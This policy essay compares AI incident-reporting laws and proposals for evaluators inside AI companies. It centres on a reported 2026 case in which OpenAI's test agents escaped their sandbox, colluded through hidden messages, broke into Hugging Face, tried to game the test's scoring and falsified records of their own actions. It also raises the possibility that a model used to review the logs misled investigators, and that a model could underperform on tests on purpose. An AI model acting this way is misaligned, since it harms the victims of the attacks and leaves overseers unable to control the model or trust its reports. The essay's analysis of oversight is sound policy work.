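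In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials concluded that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That conclusion is understandable given the list, since the break-in injured nobody. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under that bill, an incident that clearly raised the risk of severe harm could count even if it hurt nobody.

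California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that he opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and followed it with a subpoena. He sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's allegations that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products were. The lawsuit apparently does not depend on a failure to report, since officials had already decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

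The public has so far seen almost none of the information the law has produced. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. The first summary will be the first official indication of how many incidents there have been.

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 a month after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In November Newsom's office published recommendations to widen incident reporting, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations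 Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has yet had to report under it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. She signed the amendments, which bring the act close to SB 53, on 27 March 2026.

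The main difference is the deadline. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, as Pozza, Scott and White point out. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, each report must include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

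Fast reporting matters less when few incidents have to be reported. New York's law covers almost the same four kinds of incident as California's, as summarised in Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, so the Hugging Face break-in probably would not have qualified in New York either.

Reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. This may be a good choice, because a warning that a model could break into banks would reach a department that already sets security rules for them. California's emergency office can coordinate a response but can't set security rules for most of the organisations at risk.

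The final act does not require outside audits, an idea the legislature dropped along the way, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, a tenth of the amounts the legislature originally passed.

Illinois has also enacted a law on safety plans and incident reporting for frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

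### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model above it carries "systemic risk", meaning it could do large-scale damage. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Companies plan their use of computing power in advance, so the notice can arrive before training has finished. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

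Developers of such models must test them, reduce the dangers they find, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. These cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face looks closer to such a breach than to anything on California's list.

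The Act mainly concerns models that a company puts on the European market, so it is unclear whether it covers models that are never released. Its preamble exempts models used for purely internal purposes that affect nobody's rights, but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the rules. Judges can use the preamble to interpret the Act, but it does not bind companies, so a developer could dispute that the rules apply to its unreleased model.

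The notification duty already applied when Anthropic announced Mythos, yet Commission officials were still trying to learn about the model weeks later. They had little leverage until their enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes another difference from California, where developers publish their assessments of a new model. In the EU, they send the equivalent documents directly to regulators. A company can put more in a private document than in a public one, but may not do so unless asked.

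| Rule | Threshold | Who receives reports | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 federal order | 10^26 operations | Commerce Department | Quarterly, as proposed | $10,000 or a year in prison | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | California's Office of Emergency Services | Risk summaries every three months; incidents in 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force |
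| RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | New York's Department of Financial Services | Incidents in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | European Commission | Notice in two weeks; incidents "without undue delay" | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | In force; fines possible since August |

### Attempts to override the states

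The Trump administration wants one national AI policy instead of many state laws. In December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump issued an order aimed at limiting state regulation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). Such an order can direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws and use funding to pressure states, but it cannot cancel a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

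Congress had still passed no replacement by the autumn of 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed in September, cited "inaction by Congress" as a reason for the state to go further. Two months later Newsom urged Congress to copy California's framework or at least treat it as a minimum. Meanwhile, according to Duball, companies had begun work on a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out. That framework is voluntary and does not release them from state law.

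New York's new office may let companies report incidents under federal rules instead, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and California's law has a similar provision. If Congress created its own reporting requirement, companies might have to file only once.

### How much the compute threshold misses

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan, 2026). This calls the American threshold into question. Outside estimates of the models' computing had typically been too high.

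The comparison with the law is fair. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later training that adjusts the model, and Anthropic's figure also includes later training, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong. So most of the company's 2026 models were probably not "frontier models" in the legal sense.

Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer if even one of its models had passed 10^26. A commenter on the same post, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that Mythos and Fable did, and probably Opus 5.5, but that several earlier Opus models did not. If he is right, the threshold covered the models that worried officials most. Anthropic has not published the numbers, though, and the state would have had to take the company's word for them.

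SB 53's duties depend on the model as well as the company. A large developer has to summarise the dangers of using its frontier models internally, and an incident counts only if it involves a frontier model. Nesov put Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's staff were using before its training ended, below the threshold for a frontier model. If Nesov is right, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to give California a summary about it.

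Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold catches less each year. Suppose that the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds annually. A model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden signed the order, would three years later need

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24,

which is below the EU's threshold too. The rate is invented, but any steady improvement has the same effect eventually. The EU's lower number buys some time. It doesn't necessarily cover every strong model today, since Kaplan's article adds that many of the Claude models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

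The threshold is meant to identify which companies officials should ask, not to measure danger. A company knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts training a model, so the duty to report can begin before anyone can test the model. Officials can also compare the figure with the company's chips and electricity. Kaplan thinks computing is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. There is no sign that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law.

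Legislators foresaw some of this. The Commission can change the EU threshold and designate a model as risky on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users. California's technology department must assess recent developments by 1 January 2027 and recommend any changes to the law's definitions, but only the legislature can make them.

### Revenue, spending or measured ability

A revenue threshold is simple to check because companies already report revenue to the tax authorities. New York adopted California's figure of $500 million in place of a test based on computing costs, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The figure easily covers Anthropic, but it excludes a laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing. The extra duties may also take effect late, because the test uses revenue from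 the previous calendar year. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not owe them until 2028.

Revenue is an especially poor guide to a company that keeps its best model for its own research.

A threshold based on spending would cover such a company. The original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq. That is now a small amount for the leading developers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At the newer rate, it spends $100 million in less than a day. Most start-ups would remain outside the law. However, the same chips train models and serve customers,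 so a company would have some freedom in deciding which costs to count as training.

In principle, it would be best to base the reporting duty on what a model can do. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA uses a secret score on hacking tests to decide which models are covered, though developers take part voluntarily. But a model must be tested before its score is known, so a capability threshold cannot apply as early as one based on computation or money. It would also tempt companies to test less thoroughly, and it would miss a model that deliberately did badly on the tests.

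Pretraining loss is a possible compromise. It measures how well a model predicts text at the end of the first main stage of training, before the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and both companies have published their figures over time. Kaplan considers loss a good research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One problem is that a model's pretraining loss would stay the same even if the later stage of training made it much better at hacking.

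A legislature could avoid relying on any one of these numbers. It could use spending or revenue to decide which companies must report, then require each to report on its most capable models and on any model with wide access to the company's own systems, however little computation they took. Developers would have more discretion over which models qualified, but a strong model could not go unreported because of how its computation was counted.

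### Paperwork, secrets and self-assessment

Paperwork, the most common complaint from companies, is a weak objection for the largest ones. BIS expected its quarterly rule to apply to at most 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, roughly the work of two or three full-time employees. California lets developers meet some of its duties with the technical reports they already publish about new models. Duplication is a stronger complaint. A developer might have to report one incident to New York within 72 hours, to the EU within two to 15 days and to California within 15 days, using different definitions each time. That takes up lawyers' time while engineers are trying to contain the problem, and it is a good argument for a single federal form.

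A more serious concern is keeping the reports secret. Rivals and foreign spies would be interested in descriptions of the dangerous abilities of unreleased models, and a state emergency office may not be the safest place to keep them. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing incident reports to other agencies. Companies can also leave out the most sensitive details, as government testers can when they publish results.

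Leaving things out can make a report less useful, though, as in a case from November 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic while preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. If a government report went through the same process, an official might get a conclusion with no way to check it.

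Even complete evidence can be hard to interpret. METR found that much of what it saw had several plausible explanations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. The staff of an emergency office, reading a summary once a quarter, would do worse. A report can still be useful without settling the question. An official who reads that a company is unsure whether its model can attack a power grid knows to call the company and bring in testers from CAISI. This only works if somebody reads the reports and can tell which ones need a call. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how to prioritize incident reports among the decisions California still has to make.

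Standard measures would make the reports easier to compare. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. An official who received these figures every quarter could see a sudden jump without understanding the research behind it. The figures would not show particular dangers, such as a model's skill at making weapons.

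The hardest objection to answer is that companies judge their own risks. Under SB 53, a developer chooses how to assess the danger of internal use, summarises the result itself, and decides whether an event counts as an incident. A company might sincerely judge a risk to be low, particularly when a higher estimate could delay a product. The drafters accepted this because companies have most of the technical knowledge, and the Carnegie report describes the law as trusting companies while giving government the means to check. The law makes some false statements illegal and protects certain employees who report dangers.

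The state fines are too small to change much by themselves. At $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at 3 percent of a year's revenue, or about $2 billion at that rate. A state lawsuit or a public scandal would probably worry a company more than California's fine, but officials would first have to find out that a report was false.

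In September 2026 Newsom signed two California laws, one setting up a system for certifying independent organisations to assess AI models and the other creating a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence. Developers are not yet required to hire these assessors or auditors. Under the November recommendations, such checks would be compulsory and would start during training.

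## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and proposals for evaluators inside companies

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of an AI model doing damage while its developer was still using it internally, yet California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report it. Some OpenAI staff had seen early signs weeks before, but there is no public indication that any official heard about them before the attack. This has strengthened the case for putting outsiders inside AI companies.

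### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, a model has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. The models ran as agents, meaning they used software tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction. They worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability.

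Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and found flaws in a shared software service that let them reach the internet and leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although each was supposed to be working alone.

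About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login details they had found online and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to take control of some of its servers and copy a limited amount of private data. Nobody had told them to do this. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general sale on 9 July, two days before the break-in began. The White House had spent part of June deciding whether GPT-5.6 was safe to release. That review could not have covered most of this danger, because models with no planned release do not go through it.

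### Who knew, and when

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet and swap messages | One OpenAI team, at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents probing the research network | On-call staff, who advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents had taken control of the shared service | Its incident responders |
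| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach by an unidentified attacker | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the breach to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack | The public |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. The company had 46 days between the first sighting and the break-in, and stopping the test would have taken hours. But the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They repaired the flaws they had found, reported them to the software's maker, and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out.

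OpenAI's staff collectively had enough information to stop the tests, but the team that saw the messages in May did not include the people who could have acted on them in July. A government that depends on managers' reports would not have been warned either, because the managers did not know.

OpenAI also took several days to recognise that its own agents were behind the attack in the news. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer. Two days later an alert led its staff to investigate strange activity on OpenAI's own network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same details.

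It is unclear when the federal government found out. On 23 July The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told the White House or any agency. The FBI declined to comment, and the Office of the National Cyber Director had not replied. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, so some investigators probably had the victim's account before anyone knew who the attacker was. OpenAI had no federal duty to tell the government, because there are no federal requirements to report on internal models or incidents (IAPS, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*).

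### What METR could and could not see

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let in outside investigators. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at its offices over three visits. They read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, examined the message board, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as intent on obtaining the test's solutions, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had already worked out the right answers by cheating, but thought the scoring system would check how they had got them, so they were looking for a way to fool it. Agents had also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the records, which matters to anyone who relies on such records to oversee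 a model.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Those dates left out the first signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, all about the agents, so the only public account of which employees knew what comes from OpenAI. METR did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether its planned repairs would work, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

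METR could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, the report would have been much less detailed.

There was also far too much for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR caught Sol making errors and describing other agents' conduct too charitably, and could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

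OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR wrote that, with a few exceptions it noted, the report lost nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledged that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their findings. A government inspector would not face this pressure because they would not depend on an invitation.

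### What California learned with a subpoena

A state attorney general can demand information from a company without its consent. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office sent OpenAI a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 such incidents public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

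Some of the 80 may have been trivial. OpenAI wrote in July that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack, though its review was unfinished. But the complaint also alleges that agents broke into foreign government databases that held health information, which would not be trivial if Bonta can prove it.

Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation, alleging that it responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI has not admitted this. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

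The suit relies on California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

although courts can count violations in other ways that produce much larger sums. The order Bonta wants, which would force OpenAI to change how it tests models, would matter more to the company.

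Subpoenas are useful for establishing what went wrong, but they usually come too late to help prevent it. A subpoena revealed incidents that voluntary disclosure had not. However, Bonta's office began its inquiry only after the harm, and four months after the break-in it still did not have the full list of incidents.

### The first evaluators inside

In September Anthropic promised to let in independent evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

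Anthropic began first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting employee-like access. The company wrote that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially, and that METR would publish its results. It aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from METR's November report, its first under this arrangement, so the evaluators could see much more than they could disclose.

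OpenAI's arrangement, announced on 16 November, is narrower. The participants are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, during training, testing and internal use. Transluce has six weeks to review how OpenAI tests its models' behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

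Critics think this falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

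OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners and that it had acted voluntarily, but judged that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

Under these terms, a team like Apollo's might have come across the events of May, because agents first exchanged messages during training, which is within Apollo's remit. Transluce's reviewers, who are studying how OpenAI tests its models, probably would not have. The most likely way for either group to find out would have been from the employees who had noticed, but OpenAI's rules make such conversations harder.

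None of these evaluators works for a government. They mainly publish reports, which are useful to officials but can take weeks to write and clear. In an emergency, an evaluator would need to be able to call CAISI or CISA the same day, without asking the company's permission.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

The pilots are voluntary, so a company can end or narrow them. In November Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay proposing a law that would make such access compulsory. The law would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block training it judged too risky, but Amodei does not support a general pause.

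He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. This would give officials warning time during internal use, when they have the least. Even a 60-day wait would have been 18 days longer than the period in which Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it. Evaluators could use the time to study the model before it began writing code for its successor.

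The waiting period would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and companies would presumably spend much of the period running such tests. Someone would also have to decide when a model is "much stronger", and a company in a hurry could present a large advance as a series of small ones. Evaluators inside the company matter here because they could see what staff were using the model for, which a regulator reading quarterly reports could not.

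David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to suit itself, often by supporting rules that only its largest firms can afford to follow. The suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic would be helping to design rules it had to follow, and it can pay for compliance staff much more easily than a start-up can. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's call in September for a slower pace. The largest developers may agree because they share a real fear, but they would also be likely to agree if the rules protected them.

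The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. An evaluator has little to do at a company without a frontier model, so that requirement wouldn't burden most newcomers. The wait would hurt the leading company most, because it would have to hold off from using the strongest model while competitors caught up, so it would be an odd rule for a market leader to choose out of self-interest. The government's power to block training is the part that could most easily protect incumbents, particularly if officials used secret criteria or listened mainly to established companies.

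Sacks's other objection, that the United States is in a race, is harder to answer. A wait that binds only American companies gives Chinese developers up to 90 extra days to catch up on each generation of models. Whether that matters depends on how far behind they are and how much each new model speeds up building the next, and the evidence on both is disputed.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

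American regulators have kept staff inside dangerous businesses for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A plant normally has at least two inspectors, who work there every day, walk through the control room, watch repairs and read the operators' logs.

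Federal rules require the plant to give inspectors the same immediate access as its regular employees, subject to the same security and radiation precautions. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. An OpenAI assessor who has to involve the company before talking to an unapproved employee has much weaker rights.

The NRC employs the inspectors and moves them to another site after at most seven years so they don't grow too close to the people they watch. Inspectors may not own shares in the companies they regulate. The industry pays most of the agency's costs through fees, but a plant cannot choose its inspectors or stop paying because it dislikes their findings.

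The best-known failure was at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back water at very high pressure. Inspectors had known of several symptoms, such as acid deposits and clogged filters, but nobody had connected them.

Staff at the NRC's headquarters had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let the owner run it until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to limit the owner's costs had influenced the decision, even though the agency owned no shares in the plant and its inspectors had all the access they needed.

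### Examiners in large banks

Regulators also station examiners in the largest American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, may legally examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Its teams read internal risk reports, attend meetings with managers and review loans. What they learn is confidential, and a bank may not publish it without permission. This secrecy makes bankers more candid, but it also stops the public from judging how well the examiners do their job.

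Examiners face limits on borrowing from the banks they supervise. A senior examiner who leaves the government generally has to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently oversaw. OpenAI's pilot also includes cooling-off periods, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Conflicts of interest may be a worse problem in AI than in banking, because the few people able to do the work are also the people the laboratories want to hire.

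In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets, that its London traders had bought while dozens of OCC examiners worked at the bank. A US Senate subcommittee concluded in 2013 that the bank had left the losing trades out of some of its reports to the OCC. But the bank had also reported that the traders' unit was breaking its risk limits, and the examiners had not followed this up. The size of the bets became widely known through newspaper stories.

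The inspectors at Davis-Besse, the examiners at JPMorgan and OpenAI's responders in July all had some of the evidence but didn't see what it meant. More access would have helped less than more people with the time and skill to follow up on that evidence.

A government could copy the nuclear model for AI fairly cheaply on paper. Assuming for illustration that each inspector costs $400,000 a year, two at each of five developers would cost $4 million a year, or 40 percent of CAISI's $10 million budget. Teams of 60, closer in size to those in the largest banks, would cost $120 million a year. The government would probably struggle to recruit so many qualified people at that price, given what the laboratories pay.

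AI inspectors would also have less to measure against. A nuclear inspector can check a reactor against its fixed design and written limits on temperature and pressure. AI laboratories constantly change their models and methods, and there is no agreed standard for what counts as safe. Even METR's researchers struggled to interpret what they saw at Anthropic.

### Employees who speak up

A team of employees noticed the agents' messages in late May. Employees are the only people certain to be present at every stage of a model's development and use, and they don't have to negotiate access. Governments therefore have good reason to make it safe for them to talk.

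Employees have already told the public things that their companies did not disclose. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal systems in early 2023. Executives decided not to announce it because no customer data had been lost, and they didn't tell the FBI because they assumed the hacker was a private individual, according to The Blaze, which summarised a July 2024 New York Times report. The Times reported that the company's staff and board had known since April 2023. The public learned of the breach about 15 months later, from people who knew about it.

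Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, warned its board that security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. The company fired him in 2024. He considered the warning part of the reason, which OpenAI denied. Whoever was right, colleagues thinking of raising a similar concern would have noticed the firing.

Secrecy agreements have also discouraged people from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and the company released former staff from the promise. That July, whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that other OpenAI agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

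Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter that June asking for a "right to warn". They wanted companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise them, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it mostly covers illegal acts and many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

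California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who used it what is being done. The European Union's general whistleblower law has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would give employees across the United States a federal right to challenge retaliation.

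SB 53's protection would probably not have helped the OpenAI employees who saw the messages in May. It covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and the danger they report must meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A few agents leaving notes for one another would have looked odd, but not catastrophic. A law meant to produce early warnings would have to protect people who report things that may turn out not to matter.

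That would bring more false alarms and some reports motivated by grudges, and companies would worry about losing trade secrets. Limiting protected reports to a government office with technical staff, such as CAISI, would address much of this. The office could check a report with the company before alarming anyone else, and employees wouldn't have to choose between staying silent and going to the press.

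### Evaluators, employees and board observers

| | Evaluator in OpenAI's pilot | Employee | Board observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Agreed models, tools and records | Whatever their job requires, plus internal chat | Board papers and discussions |
| Whom they can question | Approved staff, and others with OpenAI's knowledge | Colleagues | Directors and managers, at meetings |
| How long they are there | Six weeks to four months in the published terms | Often years | A few days a year |
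| What limits them | The scope and publication terms they negotiated | Fear for their job, shares or career | Confidentiality, and exclusion from sensitive items |
| The signs of May 2026 | Visible only if within scope, or if someone mentioned them | One team saw them | Invisible, since managers did not know |

A board observer would have been more useful after the 2023 hack, because OpenAI's executives told the board about it and the government could then have asked why nobody had called the FBI. Observers can help a government learn what managers know and would rather keep quiet, but they are nearly useless for problems managers have not noticed, which were the ones that mattered in July 2026.

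An employee may see something strange by accident and think nothing of it. An evaluator has the skill to interpret it and fewer career reasons to ignore it, but has to find it first. Both are most useful if they can talk to each other, so the easiest improvement to OpenAI's pilot would be to let any employee approach an evaluator in confidence. The NRC has long let nuclear plant workers take safety concerns straight to the resident inspector, and it tries to keep their names from their employers.
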